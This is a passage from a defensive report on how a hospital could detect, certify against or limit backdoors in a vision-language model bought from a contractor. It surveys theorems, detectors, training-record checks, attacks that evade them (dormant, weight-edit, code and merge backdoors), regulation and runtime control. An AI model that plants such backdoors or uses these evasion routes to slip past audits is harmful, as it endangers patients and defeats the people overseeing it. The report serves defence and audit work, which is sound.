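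*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower class of deep networks, in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. If the matrix reduces n input numbers to m, the auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so hundredfold compression would give a bound of about 0.1. The encoders in ordinary VLMs learn their first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

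The backdoor in this theorem lets the supplier find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, rather than force a chosen output.

| Theorem | Models | What the auditor can see | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, queries | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, weights | Two kinds of network with one layer of random features | Weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns are hard |
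| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks and language models | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights | A hidden-pattern problem called sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard, for keeping others from using it |

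None of these theorems covers a generative VLM that a supplier delivers as ordinary weights. A hospital with only query access is worse off. If the hospital has the model choose from a list of findings, the model is a classifier and the first theorem applies directly.

### Can a defender recognise the trigger when it arrives?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender sees the model together with one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

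1. The attacker chooses an original model from some class of models, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second model from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but agree with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

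A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. The defender uses the suspect model to label many small random samples of inputs, trains a new model on each sample, and lets the new models vote on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, most samples miss it, and the vote gives the original model's answer.

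If the defender has realistic computing power, whether a defence exists depends on the class of functions the model belongs to. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence exists. Decision trees allow an even faster defence when inputs are uniformly random. A backdoor that affects few inputs has to sit deep in the tree, so the defender only checks how deep the input goes. But for general computing circuits of practical size, Christiano and colleagues prove that there is no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

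The game doesn't fit the hospital's contractor very well. Its trigger is an input drawn at random from the distribution, which here would be one patient's X-ray, whereas the contractor deliberately chooses a grey square that works on any X-ray. Christiano and colleagues need the random draw because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily make the backdoor undetectable. Their positive results therefore don't guarantee that the hospital's run-time checks can work, and their negative result is again about a model that somebody has obfuscated.

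### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that typical ones are undetectable. In fact, the detectors described earlier found many planted backdoors.

Such backdoors also have drawbacks. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implemented the query-access version for image classification. It worked, but the cryptographic check added a lot of computation. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, for one of the white-box backdoors from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the key gives the supplier little extra power.

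Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that universal detection is impossible unless the set of possible data values is very small, though they stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings. A detector therefore has to assume something about the attacker, even if its designers don't say so. CLIP-Inspector, for example, assumes that a faint pattern over the whole image can set off the backdoor. An auditor can reasonably ask a detector's designers which attackers they had in mind.

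Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replies most directly to the cryptographic theorems. Suppose a supplier plants a backdoor only through the labels of the training examples, giving triggered examples the target output and the others a normal one. The model then has to learn from those labels which inputs count as triggered. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The supplier can't avoid this by choosing a rule too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, because the supplier's own training would then fail to learn it.

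Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a sequence was a trigger depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule. Defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance.

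The result is encouraging for defenders, but it would not help the hospital much. An auditor starts without any labelled triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them. The theorem covers reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes suppliers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training or optimise the poisoned inputs, and the hospital's contractor could do all three.

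Another gap is that models can memorise individual triggers. Under the hard rule, the backdoored models still separated the triggers they had trained on from the other training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy. Under Kaneko's definition this is a failure, because what they learned didn't extend to new triggers, but it might satisfy a contractor who needed only a few working triggers.

Kaneko also tried to get the labelled examples using PICCOLO, one of the trigger searches that Yan and colleagues tested. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. For triggers of one or two strings, PICCOLO's examples were as useful as perfectly labelled ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. For ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was given the target output, which an auditor would not have.

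### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer might be able to remove a backdoor that no one can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and credits it to Or Zamir.

The approach comes from an older idea about correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo some fixed n, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be correct, without ever learning which inputs were faulty.

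To apply the method to a bought model, the buyer runs the model on random inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the original input, without running the model directly on that input, which an attacker may have prepared. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so the supplier has little control over the result. Goldwasser and colleagues define success as producing essentially the same answers as a clean model that the buyer would trust, whatever the supplier delivered.

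The guarantee does not require the buyer to trust the supplier. The buyer has to check, using ordinary tests, that the delivered model is accurate on average. The buyer also has to assume that the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial, or a simple rule such as a shallow decision tree, which are the cases the proofs cover.

That assumption is a problem for X-rays, because a hospital wouldn't need a VLM if a diagnosis were close to a linear function of the pixels. The linear method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a region, which X-rays are not, and it magnifies errors. In its basic form, the method needs a delivered model accurate to within δ/(20n) to give an answer accurate to within δ, where n is the number of values in the input. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the delivered model would have to be about 3 million times as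 accurate as the final answer. An improved version reduces this factor, but only if errors in the correct answers are random and not malicious. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and none of the proofs covers free text.

### Certificates that count poisoned examples

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that an attack within stated limits can't change the result. One way to get a certificate is to divide the training data. Christiano and colleagues credit Levine and Feizi with an early version of this in 2020.

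Suppose the hospital gets the contractor's 20,000 X-rays and reports, divides them into 101 parts, and tunes one copy of the base model on each part. For a new X-ray, 80 copies answer "pneumonia" and 21 answer "healthy". Each training example went to only one copy, so one poisoned example can change at most one vote. Changing 29 votes would still leave "pneumonia" ahead 51 to 50. The hospital therefore has proof that 29 or fewer poisoned examples can't have changed this answer.

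This certificate is unusually strong in one respect. It makes no assumption about the trigger, so it holds for patches, words and combinations of the two, including a trigger planted in text and set off by an image. But it depends on three things that the hospital can't take for granted:

- Someone the hospital trusts has to do the training, so the certificate can't cover the model that the contractor delivered.
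- The contractor must have poisoned no more examples than the certificate allows. In *BackdoorVLM*, about 200 poisoned examples in 20,000 were enough for many attacks, and 200 examples could reach all 101 copies.
- The public base model has to be clean, because a backdoor in it could control every vote.

A domain shift doesn't invalidate the proof but can make it less useful. On X-rays from an unfamiliar machine, the copies may disagree more, and a vote of 52 to 49 is safe against only one poisoned example. Each copy is also trained on only about 198 X-rays, so it would probably be inaccurate. Free-text reports rarely match word for word, so the hospital would have to reduce each one to a finding before counting votes.

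### Certificates that limit the size of a change

Randomised smoothing takes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. A small change to the input makes little difference to the noisy copies, so it can't change the result. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, a standard theorem says that no change smaller than

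R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With brightness from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 99% give R ≈ 1.2. A 20 × 20 pixel grey square that changes each pixel by 0.5 has size √(400 × 0.25) = 10, far outside the guarantee. More noise would increase R, but it could also hide a small tumour.

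In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that smoothing neutralises backdoor triggers well below a chosen size, whatever the supplier did to the model. Guaranteeing accurate answers requires further assumptions about the inputs and the correct answers. They also warn that a supplier who knows the noise level used for smoothing can use a larger trigger.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* goes further and rejects smoothing as a defence against malicious suppliers. The two papers are less opposed than they seem, because smoothing can stop a small mark from changing a correct answer but can't help if the supplier has made the model wrong about a particular X-ray and every similar image. The model would then give the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies.

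Another form of smoothing adds noise to the training data, trains many models and combines their answers. It protects against poisoned examples that differ only slightly from clean ones. As with dividing the data, the hospital would have to do the training, and a contractor who wrote the examples had no reason to keep the differences small.

Smoothing an image also doesn't protect against a trigger word in the question, and a text version would need a different way to measure the size of a change. Domain shift is another problem. A model that tolerates noise on one hospital's X-rays may give less consistent answers on another's, which shrinks R, and the certificate may then cover almost nothing.

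### Certified detection

*CBD* (Xiang et al., 2023) certifies a detector instead of a model's answers. The detector scores each image classifier. To limit false alarms, it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the alarm threshold by comparison with known cases. The paper proves that the detector will catch any backdoor whose trigger is small enough and robust enough to noise.

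They tested it on triggers of size 0.75 or less, measured as in smoothing. A trigger of size 0.75 can change every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by about 3.5 of 255 brightness levels. The table separates the backdoored models that the detector found from those that the theorem guaranteed it would find.

| Images | Found | Guaranteed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
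| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The guarantee weakened on the most varied collection, which suggests it may be weaker for VLMs too. It also depends on properties of the trigger that the auditor can't measure without the trigger. If the detector passes a model, the auditor can conclude only that the model has no backdoor of the kind the guarantee covers. A dishonest supplier can avoid the guarantee by choosing a larger or more fragile trigger.

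The limit on false alarms holds only if a clean model from the supplier resembles the clean cases used to set the threshold, and a model tuned on X-rays may not. The detector examines image classifiers, so its guarantee doesn't cover triggers in text or models that write reports.

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no certificate of any of these kinds for a VLM, though it was too limited to show that none exists. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review of attacks on CLIP-type models, discusses a defence called CleanCLIP. It reduced attack success rates in experiments, but there is no proof that it would do so for a new trigger.

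The hospital could make certification easier by restricting what the model does. If its software always sends the same question and accepts only answers from a list of ten findings, only the image can vary, and the answers are easy to count. Smoothing could then certify that no image change below a certain size alters the finding, even if the contractor planted the trigger in text. The certificate would still not cover the grey square, which is too large a change.

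## Can records of how the model was made replace inspection?

A search of the weights has to allow for every trigger the contractor might have chosen. Records of how the contractor made the model could avoid this problem. If the hospital knew that the contractor had started from a clean base model, tuned it with clean data and code, and changed nothing afterwards, it could rule out the grey square and every other trigger at once. However, each of these steps is hard to prove.

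### Signatures and bills of materials

To sign a model file, the contractor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the key holder signed it. Signing takes almost no effort and needs no tolerance, but it proves nothing about what is in the file, so a contractor who has planted the grey square can still sign the backdoored model.

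Signatures are more useful for the base model. If its developer signs each release, the hospital can check that the contractor started from the genuine model rather than an altered copy uploaded under a similar name.

A bill of materials for AI lists what went into a model, such as the base model and its version, the datasets, the training code and any adapters. If the list includes a hash of each item, the hospital can check that the X-rays the contractor hands over are the ones listed. It can't tell from the list whether the contractor also used something else, or whether the listed items produced the delivered weights. According to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), developers' statements about training data tend to be general and unverifiable, especially for fine-tuning. The list is still useful because, if someone later finds a backdoor in a public base model, the hospital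 can look up whether its own model was built on it.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

Someone the hospital trusts could repeat the fine-tuning with the listed base model, data, code and settings, then compare the resulting weights with the delivered ones. A close match is good evidence that the listed inputs produced the model, but not that those inputs are clean. If the contractor lists all 20,000 training examples and 200 of them are poisoned, the retrained model will learn the same backdoor and its weights will still match. The hospital would also have to check the data for poisoned examples.

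Even an honest contractor's weights won't exactly match those from a repeat of the training, because hardware noise makes each run end with different weights (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). Processors that do many calculations in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the differences build up over many steps. The hospital therefore has to tolerate some difference, and a dishonest contractor can try to keep the backdoor's effect on the weights within that tolerance.

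Choi and colleagues reject repeating training in full as a routine check on AI developers, because a government would need to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Repeating one fine-tuning job is much cheaper. Suppose the base model has 7 billion parameters, each X-ray and its report take up 800 tokens, and the contractor went through the 20,000 examples three times. The training would then cover 48 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the job would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A data-centre processor that manages 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in just under three hours. The hospital could afford several runs, which would show how much the results vary without tampering.

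### Checking part of the record

An auditor who can't repeat the whole training run can repeat parts of it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer hands over a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and a record of the data used between them. The auditor then repeats a few of the stretches of training between checkpoints. Developers may be reluctant to share such records for commercial reasons.

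Choi and colleagues extend this into what they call proof-of-training-data. Let W₀ be the checkpoint at the start of a stretch, W the contractor's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ the auditor's own result. The auditor accepts the stretch if

‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖) < ε,

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two sets of weights and ε is the tolerance. The denominator is the average distance that the two runs moved from the starting point. A larger ε lets more cheating through, and a smaller one rejects more honest contractors.

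They also propose checks that need less computation. Models do unusually well on examples they have just seen, so the auditor can compare the model's error on a listed example with its average error on examples kept out of training. In experiments with language models, the gap was on average largest at the checkpoint just after the model had trained on the example. If the contractor never used the listed data, the gap should not peak there. The auditor can also require an order of training examples that depends on a hash of the whole dataset. This makes it very hard for the contractor to invent a different dataset afterwards that would have led to the same weights. When run on 1% of the data, these checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

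Training records are poorly suited to finding backdoors, because an auditor can test only the examples listed in them, and a contractor who planted a backdoor would leave the poisoned examples out. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of 18 stretches of a training run, their memory check, which tests only the listed examples, missed it. Repeating that stretch of training revealed the addition, even when it was only 5% and came from a different source. But an auditor who repeated two stretches at random would have only an 11% chance of including the right one. Large additions also cause a visible jump in the weights, so the auditor can see which stretch to repeat. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest additions to a few stretches would escape detection, and that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors.

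### Checking one training step at a time

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) presents Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method designed to detect backdoors. The auditor takes the weights from just before a training step and repeats the step with the examples the contractor declared, but updates only the output layer, which scores possible next words. Over a single step, this should give nearly the same output layer as full training, because the changes to earlier layers haven't had time to affect it. If the contractor secretly used other examples, the auditor's output layer will differ from the contractor's by more than a tolerance, which the auditor sets from repeated honest runs. Checking a step was up to three times as fast as training it.

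Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They poisoned part of a batch (the examples used in one training step) but declared the data clean. In three of the models, the output layer shifted markedly when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In Llama-3.2-1B, the shift appeared only at 50%, but at 25% a backdoor already made the model refuse 88.1% of requests with the trigger. The model also refused 32.0% of requests without the trigger, so ordinary testing might have caught the backdoor. Checking a few more layers made the method more sensitive.

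The hospital's contractor could poison far less of each batch. If 200 of the 20,000 examples are poisoned and the contractor trains in batches of 16, only about 15% of batches contain a poisoned example. Most of those contain just one, which is about 6% of the batch and below the lowest rate in the experiments. The method also assumes that the auditor and the contractor use identical hardware. It works poorly with LoRA, which usually leaves the output layer unchanged. It is also less reliable when one check covers several steps, so the auditor needs the weights from immediately before each step. A contractor is unlikely to have kept those weights unless the hospital asked for them in advance.

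Cryptography could in principle remove the need for tolerances by proving that a stated computation produced the weights. In 2023, Choi and colleagues judged such methods too slow to be practical for training.

### Changes made without training

Training records can also miss a backdoor that involved no training. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in five VLMs by directly editing less than 0.03% of each model's weights, at a cost of under $30 a model. A contractor could do the same after the last recorded step. The hospital would therefore have to compare the delivered file with the final checkpoint, and repeat the last stretch of training in case the contractor had edited that checkpoint too.

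Inspection worked better than records in this case. An AI agent that could read the weights, but not run the model or see a clean copy, flagged every edited model and none of the clean ones. But the study covered only a few models, and the agent relied partly on finding unusual weights concentrated in a few layers. Later fine-tuning might make such edits harder to detect.

### A backdoor already in the base model

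Even a complete and honest record of the fine-tuning leaves out how somebody else made the base model. Fine-tuning without malicious intent often weakens a backdoor in the base model, as retraining on Swedish traffic signs did in the BadNets experiments. But an attacker can design a backdoor that the buyer's own fine-tuning activates.

Li, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with CLIP in *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026). They simulated a buyer's fine-tuning on a public image collection and adjusted the base model so that its backdoor would become active only after fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on clean images from five other collections. The trigger was a faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. The table shows the range of success rates across the five collections for this attack and three older ones.

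| Backdoor in the base model | Before honest tuning | After honest tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2–99.8% | 4.5–63.6% |
| Blended | 98.8–100.0% | 28.7–86.2% |
| BadCLIP | 98.5–100.0% | 74.2–98.1% |
| Dormant Backdoor | 0.1–0.6% | 99.2–99.7% |

The dormant backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 1.8 percentage points. In a related test on one image collection, the attacker had images from that collection but of different classes. The backdoor still worked 96.5% of the time after full fine-tuning.

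The base model passed seven defences, including Neural Cleanse. Li and colleagues explain that existing defences assume the backdoor is active before fine-tuning. A buyer should therefore scan the model again after tuning it. Testing a suspicious pattern on the base model is also less informative, because a dormant backdoor's trigger would work only on the tuned model. The hospital might see no effect there and accuse an honest contractor.

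The experiments covered only image classification and included no medical images. The simulated buyer tuned the model on just 16 images per class, and tuning on 20,000 X-rays could move the weights much further than the attacker anticipated. The target was always the first class in the buyer's list, which suggests that the attacker has to guess at least one label the buyer will use, and "healthy" would be an easy guess for chest X-rays.

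### Backdoors in the code and after merging

A delivered model may come with its own code, which defines how the layers fit together and runs whenever the hospital loads the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in this code. The backdoor checks the question for a particular word and, if the word is there, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal signals. One version of the vector made Qwen3-VL refuse to answer 100% of triggered questions and LLaVA-1.5 refuse 98.7% to 99.8%, without changing accuracy on other questions.

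Records of the training data would not reveal this backdoor, because the attack needs no poisoned examples. Briglia and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the check for the trigger word unchanged, since the check has no trainable parameters. Fine-tuning could still weaken the backdoor's effect, because it can change the later layers that process the vector the backdoor adds.

They also tested whether people could find the backdoor by reading the code. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners spent 15 minutes comparing clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models, without knowing that any file might contain a backdoor. Nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored versions. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but their task was easier than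 a real audit because they had only the relevant files to read.

Software could compare the contractor's code with the developer's official code and list every added line in seconds, but somebody would still have to judge what each line does. The hospital could avoid this review by refusing the contractor's code and loading the weights into the official version. A contractor who has only tuned a standard public model should not need to change how its layers work.

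If the hospital has to run the contractor's code, it can monitor the model in use. Briglia and colleagues trained a detector on how a model's internal signals normally change from one layer to the next. On Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 triggered questions and 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, a model that matches images to text, it flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs and 9.9% of clean ones. They warn that an attacker could make the abnormal change less visible by spreading it over several layers.

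Merging a model's weights with another's can also change its behaviour. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* that a backdoor can stay undetected in one language model and become active after a merge. The hospital therefore has to audit the merged model itself.

### What the hospital gains by tuning the model itself

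A hospital that can repeat the fine-tuning can use the model it produces and discard the contractor's. It doesn't need to compare the two models, so it doesn't matter that two runs never match exactly. The table shows which sources of a backdoor this removes.

| Possible source of the backdoor | With the contractor's records | If the hospital does the tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples left off the list | Repeating the training may reveal them | Removed |
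| Poisoned examples on the list | The hospital can check the data | Remains if it uses the contractor's data |
| Edits to the finished weights | Comparing weights may reveal them | Removed |
| The contractor's code | Comparing code may reveal it | Removed if the hospital uses official code |
| The base model | The hospital learns which one it was | Remains |
| Merging with another model | The hospital learns of it if the contractor lists it | Removed if the hospital doesn't merge models |

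Each training run in the example takes only about three processor-hours, though finding good settings may take many runs. The hospital also needs people who can train and test a VLM, and its model may be less accurate than the contractor's. The hospital can compare the two models on its 2,000 test X-rays.

Trustworthy data could cost much more. If the hospital's own radiologists wrote new reports for all 20,000 of the contractor's images, at five minutes each, the work would take about 1,700 hours. The hospital could save most of that time by using X-rays from its own archive, which already have reports, but staff would have to collect them, remove patients' details and check their quality. A cheaper compromise is for the hospital to buy the contractor's data and settings and run the final training itself with official code. The contractor could then plant a backdoor only through the data,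 where the hospital can look for it.

The hospital can't remove the risk from the base model this way. It can choose a developer it has reason to trust, verify the developer's signature, and scan the model before and after tuning. It could also tune a second base model from an unrelated developer on the same X-rays and send a radiologist any case on which the two models disagree. Backdoors in the two base models would be unlikely to share a trigger, although poisoned examples in the shared data could still affect both models. The second model would add about three processor-hours of training per run, and the hospital would have to run two models on every X-ray.

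## What should purchase contracts and certificates require?

If the hospital buys the contractor's model instead of tuning its own, the auditor can examine only what the contractor agrees to hand over. The hospital has to settle what that includes before the work starts, because some records the auditor needs will exist only if the contractor saves them during training. It can't rely on the law for this, because as of October 2026 none of the main European and American rules on AI security and auditing seems to require anyone to test a model for backdoors.

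### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a backdoor test. For high-risk AI systems, Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate a model's training data or pre-trained components. This would cover both poisoned X-rays and a backdoored base model. But the article doesn't mention backdoors or specify a test, and "where appropriate" leaves room to argue that a particular system doesn't need one.

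The requirement is also worded for outside attackers. Systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave, and the hospital's contractor is not clearly a third party. It is probably the system's provider, the Act's term for a firm that puts a system on the market under its own name. Providers must meet the requirement, so the firm the hospital is worried about would be responsible for preventing poisoning.

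These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A model that reads X-rays would probably fall into the second group. Even once the rules apply, a provider may find it hard to know what the article demands. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared its wording with machine-learning research and found shortcomings.

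ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, notes that an organisation running an AI system can become its provider under the Act by changing it. A hospital that tunes a model itself to avoid the contractor's backdoors might therefore take on the provider's legal duties as well.

The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, a category that would include many public base models. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 suggest that a firm modifying such a model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The contractor's tuning job needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10²², so the contractor would be below the threshold by a factor of more than 10,000.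 The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and its security chapter covers only developers of the most advanced models.

The ETSI standard is more useful to a buyer. It is voluntary, but the hospital can make it binding by writing it into the contract. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The contractor counts as a "developer" because it adapts a model, so it must test the model's security, keep an audit trail and publish hashes of the model's components. The hospital counts as a "system operator" and must check the supplier, run its own tests before use, keep logs and have an incident plan. The standard recommends, but does not require, independent testers and new tests after a major update.

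A contractor could meet all of these requirements and still deliver a model with the grey-square backdoor. It could test the model on ordinary X-rays, leave the poisoned examples out of the audit trail and publish a correct hash of the backdoored file. The standard covers data poisoning but doesn't mention backdoors, and it acknowledges that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

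US guidance on backdoors is not binding. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes backdoor attacks at length. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which lists "models with intentionally placed backdoors" as a risk. CAISI asked what documents from a model's developer would help firms that build on the model. But the request covers only agents, which are systems that can act on their own, so it excludes a model that only writes X-ray reports. CAISI also evaluates finished models, but the headline findings of its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concern performance, cost, security and censorship, not backdoors.

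US federal and defence purchasing rules bind government agencies and their suppliers, so they might apply to a military hospital but not to a private one. Agencies, too, lack detailed guidance on hidden modifications to AI systems. In their report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) found no framework that defines levels of protection against such tampering or gives concrete advice on defending against it, and they recommend that NIST write a voluntary one.

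California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. One bars unregistered auditors from selling certain audits from 2029 and sets rules for auditors' independence and reports (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a backdoor scan that a hospital chooses to order wouldn't automatically count. The other law creates a class of state-designated verification organisations but explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire them (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a patient sues, an audit under that law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

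An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further than those of California and New York by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build frontier models, the most advanced ones. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly concerns catastrophic risks (LegiScan, 2026, *IL SB0315*). The hospital's contractor is almost certainly too small for the law to apply.

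| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it name backdoors? | What testing does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but it names data and model poisoning | Measures against poisoning "where appropriate" |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | No, but it names data poisoning | General security tests before release and before use |
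| NIST taxonomy and CAISI request | Nobody | Yes | None |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, from 2029 | No | None, but it governs audits under other state laws |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that seek state designation | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with audits from 2028 | It addresses catastrophic risks in general | A yearly audit of compliance |

### Audits, records and limits on the model

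Without a rule to follow, the hospital has to decide what kind of assurance to pay for. It can have an auditor inspect the model, require records of how the contractor made it, or assume that it might have a backdoor and limit the harm. Banerjee and Aarne consider all three kinds of approach underdeveloped and recommend combining them, but a hospital with a limited budget still has to decide which to start with.

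Supporters of inspection want evidence from the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne call this "model auditing and evaluation", and include both tests of behaviour and analysis of the weights. Bucknall and colleagues also argue for access to a model's internals. Inspection lets the auditor examine the file the hospital will run, without relying on the contractor's claims about it. Scanning also takes little computing time. The objection is that nobody knows how often the detectors would be wrong about a report-writing model tuned on X-rays. Cryptographers have also shown that some backdoors can defeat every practical detector, at least in simpler models.

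Supporters of documenting a model's origin want to prevent anyone from inserting a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe this as securing the computers used for training, filtering the training data, and keeping auditable records of that data and its sources. Such records help against every kind of trigger, but they are reliable only if the person who keeps them is honest.

Records are much more useful when the supplier is honest and somebody else planted the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of the language model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safety rules. Developers who had recorded the source and date of all their data could have checked whether they had used the same text. The ETSI standard recommends such records for this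 reason.

Supporters of the third position accept, as Banerjee and Aarne put it, "that we may never achieve certainty about system integrity". They concentrate on detecting and blocking bad behaviour during use, which they call AI control. CAISI's request mentions two older ideas from computer security that fit this approach. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access it needs for its task. In a zero-trust design, no part of a system is trusted just because it is inside the network.

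These ideas are easiest to apply to an agent, because its owner can take away its tools. The hospital's model has no tools and affects patients through what staff do with its reports. The hospital could let the model move an X-ray up the radiologists' queue but never down or out of it. A false "healthy chest" would then leave the patient no worse off than without the model, provided the radiologist reads the X-ray before seeing the report and isn't influenced by it. This protection works whatever the trigger is, but a backdoor that makes the model report disease in healthy patients could still fill the top of the queue with them.

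This requires radiologists to keep reading every X-ray, which removes much of the reason for buying the model. They could instead recheck a random sample. If the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day and radiologists recheck 5% of those the model calls healthy, that adds at most about 50 readings, or roughly four hours of work at five minutes each. But an attacker who used the trigger on a single patient would have a 95% chance of escaping the sample. The attacker would have to use it 59 times before the chance of at least one recheck reached 95%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Random checks therefore offer little protection to a single patient whom an attacker has chosen, though they can expose an attack on many patients.

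Where the hospital should start therefore depends on how it will use the model. An expensive backdoor audit is hard to justify if a radiologist reads every X-ray first and uses the model as a second opinion. If the model will clear patients by itself, no audit available today gives enough assurance, and the hospital should limit the model's role before it spends money on detectors. For uses between these two, an audit and good records can reduce the risk that limits on the model's role have to address.

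### Trade secrets and small suppliers

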